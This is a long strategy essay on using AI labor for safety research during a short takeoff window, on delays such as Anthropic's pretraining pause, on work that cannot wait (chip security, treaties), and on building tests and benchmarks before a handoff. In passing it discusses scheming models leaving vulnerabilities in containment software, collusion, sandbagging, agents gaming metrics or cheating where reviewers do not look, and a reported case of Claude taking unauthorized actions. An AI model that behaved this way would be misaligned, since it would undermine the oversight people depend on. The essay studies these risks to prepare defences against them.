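Even a window of several months may be short compared with the work required. In one hypothetical case, a careful company is ahead of its rivals, but the nearest is three months from setting off a runaway software explosion. To deal with this safely, the company needs advances in machine learning, the theory of agents and philosophy that would take human researchers between 25 and 125 years.

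25 years ÷ 0.25 years = 100

125 years ÷ 0.25 years = 500

The company's AI systems therefore have to make progress 100 to 500 times as fast as people do. That may be possible if nobody slows them down. Thinking 50 times as fast as people provides a factor of 50. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 provides another factor of ten under the earlier labor model's square-root penalty for parallel work, for a total of 500.

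Supervision is much slower. To check this kind of work, people have to read the research, learn the new methods and develop a feel for the subject, which can be nearly as hard as doing the research. If the best oversight methods let supervised AI systems work ten times as fast as people, then in three months they would do two and a half years of work, a tenth of the minimum.

The company then has a strong reason to hand off the work before it has good grounds to trust the systems. Testing them properly makes the deadline harder to meet, because two months of tests leave one month for the work and raise the ratio to between 300 and 1,500. If the current models are too slow for that, the company may train stronger ones, but these take time to build and are probably more likely to scheme, so they need more testing, which leaves even less time. The company can avoid this by handing off early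 to the weakest models that can do the job, as Greenblatt also recommends.

This conclusion depends on several guesses. Nobody has measured the workload, and if the company needs only five years of progress, the ratio is 20. Nobody knows how much supervision would slow the systems, or whether 100,000 of them could work productively on a few hard conceptual questions. The example also assumes that the company can't succeed without finishing the work, but the rival might suffer a setback or a government might intervene. The company would lose those chances if it handed control to a scheming AI in the first month.

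The ratio also depends heavily on the deadline. An extra year would lower it to between 20 and 100, and two extra years would lower it to between 11 and 56. With two extra years, supervised systems working ten times as fast as people would finish 22.5 years of research. That is nearly enough to meet the low estimate of 25 years without an early handoff, but far short of the high estimate of 125.

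### Buying time by slowing down

Amodei has asked for about that much time. In his September essay he wrote that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to understand, so the same delay would achieve more now.

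He wants companies to take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm that they have. He doesn't propose to stop training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Those governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic can take only the first of these steps, admitting the evaluators, on its own.

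*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) followed this with an outline for legislation and a list of Anthropic's own measures. One was to hold off on pretraining its next model (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of data). Anthropic had planned to begin in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur), Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

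Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the year or two that Amodei wants. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 researcher-years of work, some of it on security rather than research, although the reassignments may last longer than the delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week delay gives up half of it.

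Whether Anthropic's delay lengthens the window for everyone depends on other companies. If a rival builds the first system that people can't restrain, and builds it on schedule, the window closes when it would have without the delay. The delay could still make Anthropic's own models safer and harder to steal.

Some critics think Anthropic's measures are far too weak. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI doesn't think anything in Amodei's legislative proposals would stop a dramatic acceleration. The proposals include a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

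Others doubt that outsiders can tell whether the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on October 26, that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, but notes that the company's products came out as usual in the meantime. The difficulty of verifying a delay is a serious problem if delays are supposed to reassure rivals, because a company has little reason to wait if it can't see its competitor waiting.

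Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar criticism of earlier pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had stopped some of its training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where its agents work. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the pause was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the time to put in place the serious preventative controls he thought were still missing.

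The proposals could also do harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models case by case could amount to "safety-washing", in which companies continue as dangerously as before but with official approval. They object more to the proposed legislation than to the delay, but a delay can mislead in the same way if people take six quiet weeks as evidence that the next model is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build this technology safely, or would notice if it couldn't.

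A much longer delay by Anthropic alone has a different drawback. If it waited a year, its rivals would probably overtake it, and it would be studying the safety of models that were no longer the most dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, and a larger lead would leave more time for a joint delay.

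The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a six-week delay would hold back more than a year of progress at today's pace. A company therefore has a reason to save some of its lead for later, provided that it still has a lead then and is willing to use it to slow down.

A speed limit would avoid having to choose the moment. Ord mentions a cap on how much capabilities may increase per month as one possible restriction. If developers could progress at no more than twice today's pace, a sweet spot that would take two years to cross at today's pace would last at least a year. The cap would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, and it would have to cover models used only inside companies, because those are the ones used for AI research.

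## Which work cannot wait for AI labor?

A cap on the speed of AI progress has to exist before developers reach that speed. AI systems could later draft a much better cap in an afternoon, but by then the leading company might refuse to accept it, and more AI labor wouldn't change that. AI labor may also come too late for other safety work, or may not provide what that work lacks.

### A test for deferral

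A team can leave a problem to AI labor if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Will AI systems that can solve the problem arrive before it does serious harm?
2. Is more thinking what the problem lacks?
3. Will someone be willing and able to act on the answer?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the search for new drugs as an example of work that can often wait. Finding promising molecules takes a lot of thinking, and companies will gladly develop whatever AI systems find. Clinical trials are less suited to waiting, because patients have to take a drug for months before anyone knows whether it works. A drug company could therefore put off some of the search but should still prepare for trials. Many problems can be divided this way, so it helps to consider separately whether each part can wait.

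Whether a task can wait for AI labor depends on its *lead time*, the calendar time it needs from start to finish, however much labor is available. Suppose AI systems can help from January 2028 and a problem becomes dangerous in January 2029. A task with a lead time of three months can wait for them, but one with a lead time of two years has to start by January 2027, a year before they can help.

Nobody knows the real dates, so we can only estimate the probability that a problem can wait. If there is a 90% chance that AI systems will deal with a problem in time, working on it now keeps roughly a tenth of its value. That is a good reason to prefer other work, but a problem that is important enough would still deserve some attention.

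*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post on AI strategy from the research group Forethought, recommends a stricter default, under which strategy researchers assume that a question about the later stages of takeoff can wait unless they have an active reason to think otherwise. For example, they would put off designing a legal system for people and superintelligent agents to share, but might work now on laws for managing weaker AI. The post gives a rough guess of five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15, for the capacity for strategy research to reach 100 times today's level. It also suggests working out a quick first answer to a postponed question, in case postponing it is a mistake. Strategy research is almost entirely thinking, so this default is less suitable for work that needs people to build things or vote.

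### Challenges that come before superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against deferring nearly everything except alignment, because of what could happen before aligned superintelligence exists. The common argument for deferring is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other problem would matter, while an aligned one could solve the other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

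For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arrive before the risk of takeover by AI itself, since it would be easier for AI systems to help people who already have some power than to start from nothing.

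People can sometimes delay a challenge. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until most countries approve, which would give them time to work out the rules with AI help. But they would have to make that agreement before the first probe left.

Some solutions also become unavailable while people wait. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build later. The last major international agreement on the use of outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been in office for years, so anyone who wants more responsible leaders has to start before they take office. Machine learning researchers could collectively refuse to work for reckless companies, but they lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

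### Sharing power before anyone holds it

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will hold it. They call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it.

In one example, the US and China are racing to build superintelligence. Before either succeeds, they could make a binding agreement that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both give it 20% on average, but with the guarantee it can't end up with nothing.

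This depends on diminishing returns: the first fifth of the world's resources is worth more to a country than the last fifth. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root. Having everything is then worth 1, and having 20% is worth about 0.45. A 20% chance of having everything is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, less than half as much as a guaranteed 20%. The other country, with an 80% chance of winning, also gains, because a guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 to it, compared with 0.80 for the gamble.

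Once that country has won, sharing would reduce its value from 1 to 0.89, so it has no reason to agree. The room for a deal shrinks well before then:

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Smallest share the weaker country would accept | Largest share the stronger country would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both sides also have to recognize how uncertain the outcome is. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no deal can satisfy both. A deal also won't appeal to a leader who cares as much about the last fifth of the world as about the first.

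The hardest part is making the winner keep the deal. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers "dubiously enforceable promises", such as a bill in which the US Congress makes commitments to other nations. These can be worth having even if they will probably be broken. In the square-root example, if each country has a 10% chance of keeping the deal when it wins, the weaker country's expected value rises from 0.20 to about 0.22. But if the weaker country would certainly keep the deal and the stronger one certainly wouldn't, the weaker country's expected value falls to 0.09, and it shouldn't sign.

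Advanced AI might make promises easier to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that both sides could verify and that would hold them to an agreement. But the bots might become available only when one country is clearly about to win and no longer wants them. Countries could agree to a deal in principle now and leave AI labor to work out how to enforce it. *Which questions can't we punt?* would postpone work on long-lasting deals, such as how to divide up galaxies. That seems right for the details, but postponing the agreement in principle as well would miss the period when both sides have the most reason to agree.

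The same argument applies within a country. Today almost everyone in the US might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that power, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions and more means to do so.

### Cotra's advice on long lead times

Ajeya Cotra reaches a similar conclusion. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on October 20, 2025, and 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she advised people to ask what AI systems will be worst at *relative to their other abilities*. She expects the systems to understand the situation better than people do now, and to think and move faster. People can contribute before the window opens by starting work that inherently takes a long time to set up.

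One of her examples is infrastructure against engineered diseases, including stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment. Another is social consensus. She thinks it takes years before decision-makers would naturally consider an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI down and spend computing power on safety in the meantime. If nobody has prepared them, they may not think to ask AI systems to work out the details.

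Her main reason is that, by default, there might be only 12 months between the automation of AI R&D and uncontrollable superintelligence. A two-year project would then be useless unless it was already under way. She also expects AI systems to be better at tasks where success is quick to assess. A person can read and evaluate a policy proposal in an hour, so developers can train AI on thousands of such judgments. They get far less feedback on how to run a year-long project with thousands of workers.

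Suppose AI systems in the window can write a policy paper 100 times as fast as people but build a warehouse only twice as fast. Someone with a year to spend now could do either job. If left for later, the paper would take AI systems under four days, while the warehouse would take them six months, which may be the whole window.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters, because AI might be able to help design a dangerous virus before it can help much with manufacturing masks. In that case, people would have to build the stockpile before AI labor could help. Vaccines expire and equipment needs replacing, so it is possible to start too early, but a stockpile started too late may not protect anyone.

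### Delays that thinking cannot remove

Cotra says that building social consensus takes years, but she gives no exact figures for her examples. Other cases give some idea of the time needed, though AI labor could probably have shortened each one.

Laws and institutions change slowly because people have to agree on them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply only later. ChatGPT was released while the Act was being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. If AI progress speeds up, a law could be out of date several times before it passes. This is a problem for any plan to build human-level AI, pause, and use the pause for safety work. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out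 that people who favor this plan should be preparing for the pause now.

Physical construction takes longer than design. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI systems might have planned the project better or found faster ways to train its workers. They could not have poured the concrete without capable robots, which would have had to be built first.

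Trust between organizations also takes time to build. In March 2025, engineers and security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force to work out how AI companies could protect their models against the most capable states. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described it that May as a group of around 40 people. By March 2026, its technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists, and it had published a preliminary draft of a standard, though the people thanked in the draft don't necessarily endorse all of it. AI systems could have sped up some of the research done that year, so it's unclear how much time was needed to build trust. But AI help with planning may not be enough to make fierce competitors tell one another about their weaknesses.

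Finally, some experiments have to run for as long as the effect they measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and researchers had to wait a couple of months to learn that the effect lasted that long. Three such studies in a row would take half a year, however many AI researchers worked on them. Experiments on AI systems can be shorter. For example, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person can do six months of human work in 18 days, so researchers can test its honesty over a long project in that time.

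### Securing model weights, part by part

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. RAND, an American research organization, proposed a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company needs to reach the highest level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

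*Will help arrive before the problem does harm?* AI labor will probably not arrive in time to do all the work of securing model weights. Weights are especially valuable to a thief when the model can automate AI R&D, which is around when it could do much to improve its own security. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. If a rival steals the weights, the company loses its lead and the time it could have spent on safety.

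*Is more thinking what the problem lacks?* The answer depends on the part of the problem, so the table applies the test to each of the main parts. It uses the requirements from Thiergart and colleagues and a plan for a national security effort from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Neither source divides the work between people and AI systems in this way.

| Part | What makes it slow | Do now | Leave to AI labor |
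|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielding, construction and inspection | Choose sites and build a small pilot facility | Searching designs for weaknesses |
| AI chips | Chipmakers' development cycles | Get security features into chipmakers' plans | Testing the software on finished chips |
| Staff | Vetting, and perhaps new legal powers | Begin vetting and ask for the powers | Searching access records for suspicious behavior |
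| Software | Up to billions of lines of code | Decide what the code must never allow | Auditing, rewriting and proving code correct |
| Training data | No reliable way to detect hidden attacks | Isolate new data until people have reviewed it | Research on better detection |

Chip security is the clearest case for starting early. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of these protections still depend on the computer's main processor. New security features take years to develop, and companies have to request them while the chipmaker is still planning the chip. Even if an AI system discovers the ideal feature in 2028, it can't add that feature to chips already in data centers.

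Software is the best candidate to leave for AI labor because so much of the work is reading and rewriting code. But a scheming AI could leave a vulnerability in the software that is supposed to contain it. Formal proofs reduce this danger, since a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. People still have to specify correctly what the proof should show, and they can start on that now.

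*Will someone be willing and able to act?* This is doubtful without outside pressure. IFP argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its models, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. A full-scale secure data center would cost tens of billions of dollars, and IFP thinks nobody is likely to build one without government support.

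The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the highest security level within six months of choosing to do so. They could then put off the most disruptive measures, such as disconnecting their research network from the outside world, but not the construction and chip development that make those measures possible. A company that needs full protection in January 2029 would still have to decide by July 2028. In the fastest scenarios, the whole takeoff lasts less than six months.

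Even the preparation may come too late. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. If he is right, companies will need something sooner. The small pilot facilities that IFP proposes could help, since they could run models securely even if they couldn't train them. A company that discovered after training that a model would be dangerous if stolen could move it there. The model would still have been exposed during training, but this would be better than having no secure place to put it.

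### Could AI labor speed up institutions?

Delays in passing laws and reaching agreements are less fixed than delays in construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could shorten the legal and diplomatic delays. AI diplomats could search a huge number of possible deals for one that both sides like. They could exchange secrets during the negotiation and then forget everything except the final agreement. Automated forecasters with a good record might persuade governments of a danger earlier, which would save some of the years Cotra thinks people need to absorb a new idea.

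Suppose a treaty normally takes a year to analyze and draft, a year to negotiate and a year to ratify. AI labor cuts the first stage to a month and the second to six months, but legislatures still take a year to ratify. The treaty now takes 19 months instead of 36, which is fast enough for a plan with two years to spare but not for one that depends on a six-month window. Speeding up analysis and drafting further would save at most another month.

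Cotra thinks AI systems might find an agreement that suits both the US and China and work out how to enforce it, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. They would also have to trust the AI systems involved. A government that suspects its rival of tampering with an AI diplomat will want its own experts to examine the system first, which would use up some of the time saved by using AI.

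People can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. But that was one country spending its own money on a visible danger. A treaty to restrain AI would require rivals to give something up, possibly before any disaster had convinced them to.

Making a decision faster can also change what is decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could have given Kennedy better options, but he would still have needed time to consider them.

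Officials also need to be able to use AI labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Cotra worries that AI will speed up companies much more than their regulators. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff now. If they don't, AI labor may do little to shorten their delays.

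They can also do some of the slow work of reaching agreement in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI systems doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A legislature could go further and pass a law now whose emergency powers take effect at that point. AI systems could help write the technical rules later, and officials wouldn't have to spend three years debating whether they were allowed to act.

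## What can people prepare now that AI systems can build on later?

Researchers can do part of the work on a safety problem now and leave the rest to later AI systems. The early work is useful only if those systems can use it, so people need a way to tell whether it helps.

### Hobbhahn's case for starting at once

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for scheming, argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. He thinks that a period of three months to three years might largely decide whether AI turns out well, and that anything people prepare beforehand gives them more time to make decisions during it.

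He also expects AI systems to become useful for different safety jobs at different times. They should be able to do much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before they can help with threat modeling (working out how an AI system could cause harm). A team that waits for a system able to do everything loses the progress that earlier systems could have made, which leaves the next model less safe than it could have been.

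Some results also have to come before others. For example, researchers need to measure or reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on tests of its alignment. A company that wants one model to monitor another should first check that the two won't collude. Hobbhahn would automate the earliest steps first.

He distinguishes automating a *pipeline*, a procedure people have already worked out, from automating research itself, which includes coming up with the ideas. In 2025 he thought models were ready to automate many pipelines but doubted they were ready to automate research. The agents in the August 2026 study have since come up with their own training methods, though only for problems where results are scored.

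Building tests is one of the jobs he would hand over first. People would supply the threat models, and agents would build and improve perhaps a million complex test scenarios around the clock. He thinks this skill is narrow enough that AI systems could have it at least a generation before they can automate AI R&D. Agents could also run thousands of attacks on a model in parallel to find its weaknesses. In monitoring, he expects that trying small variations, such as different prompts or training data, would bring a lot of progress and require almost no new insight. In interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, agents could label the features that researchers find.

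He expects agents to struggle with entirely new approaches to interpretability, partly because researchers have found it hard to say how to judge them. He is also less hopeful about scalable oversight and the science of deep learning, where progress depends more on ideas than on execution.

Organizations will change more slowly than software, but managers can start preparing them before the agents are ready. AI companies may need a culture closer to a military's than a start-up's, and Hobbhahn says changing any organization's culture typically takes months or years. Safety teams also need to win support inside the company before they ask for large amounts of computing power that other teams also want.

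### Precise problems and tests

"Solve alignment" is too vague a task to give an agent. Hobbhahn suggests that, in fields where he expects automation to help a lot, researchers spend a meaningful part of their time specifying projects for agents to do later instead of doing the projects themselves. This works better for research that agents can do in parallel, such as trying one method with many settings, than for a long chain of experiments, where nobody can specify the tenth before seeing the result of the ninth.

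A usable project description specifies the starting point, what result would count as success, what would count against the idea, and when to stop. The agent that studied personas settled on a method too soon, and a better description might have listed the evidence it needed before choosing one. A team can check a description by giving it to several of today's agents. If the agents work on different problems, or if experts can't agree on whether an answer counts, the description needs more work. Time is probably better spent defining the problem than suggesting solutions, since human ideas gave the agents in the August 2026 study no clear advantage.

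Tests become more important as agents produce more work. Hobbhahn imagines people choosing among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each, while some agents may be trying to game the metric used to judge proposals. A commenter on his post recommends managing a metric like published software, with numbered versions and a public record of changes. The maintainers would keep part of the test private and pay people who find ways to raise the score without improving safety. People would also check 1–2% of the automated judgments.

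Such spot checks catch common cheating better than rare cheating. If agents game 50 of 5,000 judgments and people check a random 2%, the check has about a 36% chance of missing every gamed judgment. A better sign that a test works is if models that score higher on it also improve on a measure nobody was trying to raise.

### Code that a new model can plug into

Hobbhahn wants safety pipelines that improve on the day a new model arrives, as coding tools already do. For monitoring, a team would prepare tests of whether a model colludes, sandbags or is badly misaligned. It would also build procedures for attacking models and generating new tests. When a new model arrived, the team would run the tests and, if the results were good enough, use the model in those procedures.

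A team can rehearse this now by replacing an older model in its pipeline with a newer one and recording how many days people spend repairing the pipeline and how much it improves. A month of repairs would use up a sixth of a six-month window.

Hobbhahn also wants methods that reliably turn more computing power into more safety. He suggests giving a small organization about $2.5 million to automate one safety idea, with $400,000 reserved for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, from about $6,000 to $200,000. If the results improve predictably, the funder pays for larger runs; otherwise, the organization closes or tries again. The runs would give some evidence of whether the method could make good use of a huge amount of AI labor.

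One commenter, who was trying to found such an organization, thought the infrastructure could take more than two years to set up. It may take less time now that agents write much of this sort of code.

### Failed attempts and practiced reviewers

Researchers mostly publish what worked, so an agent that reads the literature learns little about dead ends. A useful record of a failure includes which model the researchers used and why they think the idea failed. Without those details, an agent might avoid a good idea that failed only because the model was too weak. A team could test its records by giving them to half of its agents, then counting how often each half repeats a known failure and how often it drops an idea that would now work.

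Some records are more useful for testing AI systems than for training them. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished conceptual research. People could test whether an AI system can reproduce or improve on those findings. This works only if the findings stay out of the system's training data, so a research group has to choose whether to use each record for training or for testing.

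People need preparation too. Hobbhahn expects safety researchers to spend less time running projects and more time directing many automated researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton show in *TASTE* how hard it is to judge the work these systems might produce. Ten safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, their preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, about the same as chance.

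The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Agreement across all the revised judgments was still only 49%. Where researchers reported strong confidence, it was 68%, compared with 59% for such judgments before the discussion. The useful skill may be knowing which of one's judgments to rely on, although the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons.

This kind of review also takes a lot of time. Four researchers each spent 90 minutes reading a batch of 15 proposals and an hour discussing it, which comes to 40 minutes of expert time per proposal. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would take one person about four months of full-time work. A team could test whether practice makes reviewers faster by tracking how many planted errors each one finds per hour.

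### From a vague problem to a score

An agent can't do much with a goal as broad as making AI systems better at conceptual alignment research, and nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether an AI is conscious. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) start from a smaller task, in which a model reads a position and an argument against it, then rates how good the argument is. They think people can judge the quality of an argument more reliably than they can judge which side is right.

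One position in their dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what she believes, and it could be true even if her belief were wrong. A strong critique is that the "ought" comes in with the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the weak critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the strong one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 for strength and the maximum of 1 for correctness.

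**The score.** The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, and the score measures how far the model's ratings are from theirs. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which already reuses this dataset to test other models, gives the formula:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

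Each term stands for the gap between the model's rating and the expert's. *Centrality* is how much the criticized point matters to the position, *dead weight* is how much of the critique is irrelevant, and *single issue* is whether the critique keeps to one point. If the expert finds a critique too unclear to judge, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with a weight of one half. If Opus 4 also gave the weak critique 0.9 overall and matched the expert on everything else, its loss would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible.

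Changing how models are scored can change which ones look good. Epoch AI reports the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. A model that overrates every argument by the same amount would have a perfect correlation, but people who applied a pass mark to its ratings would accept too many bad arguments.

The team now needs to test the model on arguments it hasn't seen in training. It should hold back whole positions, since two arguments against the same position may overlap. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on part of the dataset and tested on critiques held back from training. After training, its ratings were much closer to the experts', mostly because it got better at recognizing poor critiques, many of them written by AI.

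Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by AI models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore game the task by recognizing who wrote each critique. Suppose people wrote half of the critiques and AI wrote the other half, and that 80% of the human critiques and 20% of the AI ones are strong. The model would then be right 80% of the time without following any of the arguments. It would be useless in the window, when agents will write most of the arguments, and an agent rewarded by it would learn to write like the researchers instead of arguing better.

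Testing on held-back data doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the held-back critiques have the same pattern. The trained judge's developers therefore also tested it on rewritten critiques, where it kept its advantage over the original model, so style can't explain the whole improvement. The strong and weak Aunt Dahlia critiques open with almost the same sentence, but the strong one is longer, so a stricter test would pad the weak one to the same length.

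The experts' own mistakes are harder to remove. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model could score well by learning her blind spots. She also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. Rechecking catches careless mistakes, but it could pull her ratings toward those of the models being tested. A team could guard against both problems by having new experts rate a new sample of arguments without seeing anyone else's ratings.

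Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset has grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. At ten minutes each, the ratings would take about nine weeks of full-time work. Even if the whole project took ten times as long, making AI labor in the window just 0.04% more productive would justify the work in the earlier model.

The score covers only part of the original problem. Claude Opus 5 leads the index, which combines this dataset with two others, with 73.6 out of an estimated achievable 91. But it did not clearly beat chance on the *TASTE* benchmark, where models choose the better of two research proposals. Only Claude Fable 5 did, narrowly, with 60% compared with an estimated 77% for experts. These scores are imprecise because the benchmark has only 92 pairs. Even so, a model good at judging arguments may be poor at choosing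 research. Models also overvalued proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, against the rubric's instructions, so an agent could raise its rating by repeating the question.

### Getting good work on tasks that are hard to check

A test can show that a model does poor conceptual work without showing how to improve it. Greenblatt proposes training AI systems on skills that require similar judgment but are easier to score, such as forecasting or making decisions in games whose rules are uncertain. Researchers would measure which kinds of training also improve conceptual work, then use more of those. For example, they could train a model on forecasting and check whether it gets better at rating arguments.

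He would also improve the feedback that models get in training. People could repair tasks that reward cheating, supervise more closely, or punish cheating heavily when they catch it. If cheating earns a reward of 1 and reviewers catch it 10% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 9 for cheating to lose reward on average. But the model may learn to cheat only in ways reviewers never catch.

Another option is to rely on good behavior carrying over from tasks that people can check, as in Carlsmith's physics example. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets for testing methods of this kind under three realistic difficulties. No method did reliably well on all three. Later researchers, human or AI, can use the datasets to tell whether a new method is better.

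Greenblatt worries that training directly on human feedback could produce an AI that does the equivalent of 30 years of work but makes much less progress than people would in 30 years. He doesn't have a specific solution he considers great. Where experts disagree about how to reason, he suggests combining several approaches. Researchers could also simulate what each approach would have predicted about past events and see which does best.

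AI companies will do some of this work anyway. Greenblatt expects them to succeed at making AI follow instructions on short tasks that people can check, because they lose customers when it fails at those. They have less reason to develop good judgment where feedback is poor, or to improve kinds of alignment research that don't make their products more useful. Safety teams' groundwork in those areas is least likely to duplicate the companies' efforts.

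### Testing readiness for handoff early

Before a handoff, people need to know whether an AI system can do good work that nobody can check. Greenblatt would test this partly in fields that people understand better. For example, developers could remove most string theory from a model's training data and see whether the model makes sensible progress from an early stage of the field. They could also give it trial projects in safety research, short exams, and situations where it could easily gain by misbehaving. He again assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately.

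Developers will keep adjusting the AI until it does well on their tests, so they may end up with a system that is good only at those tests. Greenblatt suggests checking for this by weakening the supervision. A developer might train one version with reviewers who spend ten minutes on each task, and another with reviewers who spend an hour. Experts would spend a week grading what each version produces. If the ten-minute version is much worse, the AI's behavior depends heavily on how well people can check it, and the one-hour version may also fail on work that nobody can check.

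The tests can be long. If AI systems will work for five months after a handoff at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial covers the equivalent of more than four years of human work, and people have to extrapolate the results only by a factor of five. But checking four years of conceptual work could take people many months or years.

The main reason to start early is that the tests will, in Greenblatt's view, depend on a lot of human labor and good judgment, which AI systems can't speed up much until they are nearly ready for handoff. He expects "a huge mess" if developers try to do everything in a few months while capabilities are advancing quickly. Teams could instead build rough versions of the tests for today's models, repeat them on each new model, and learn where their grading goes wrong.

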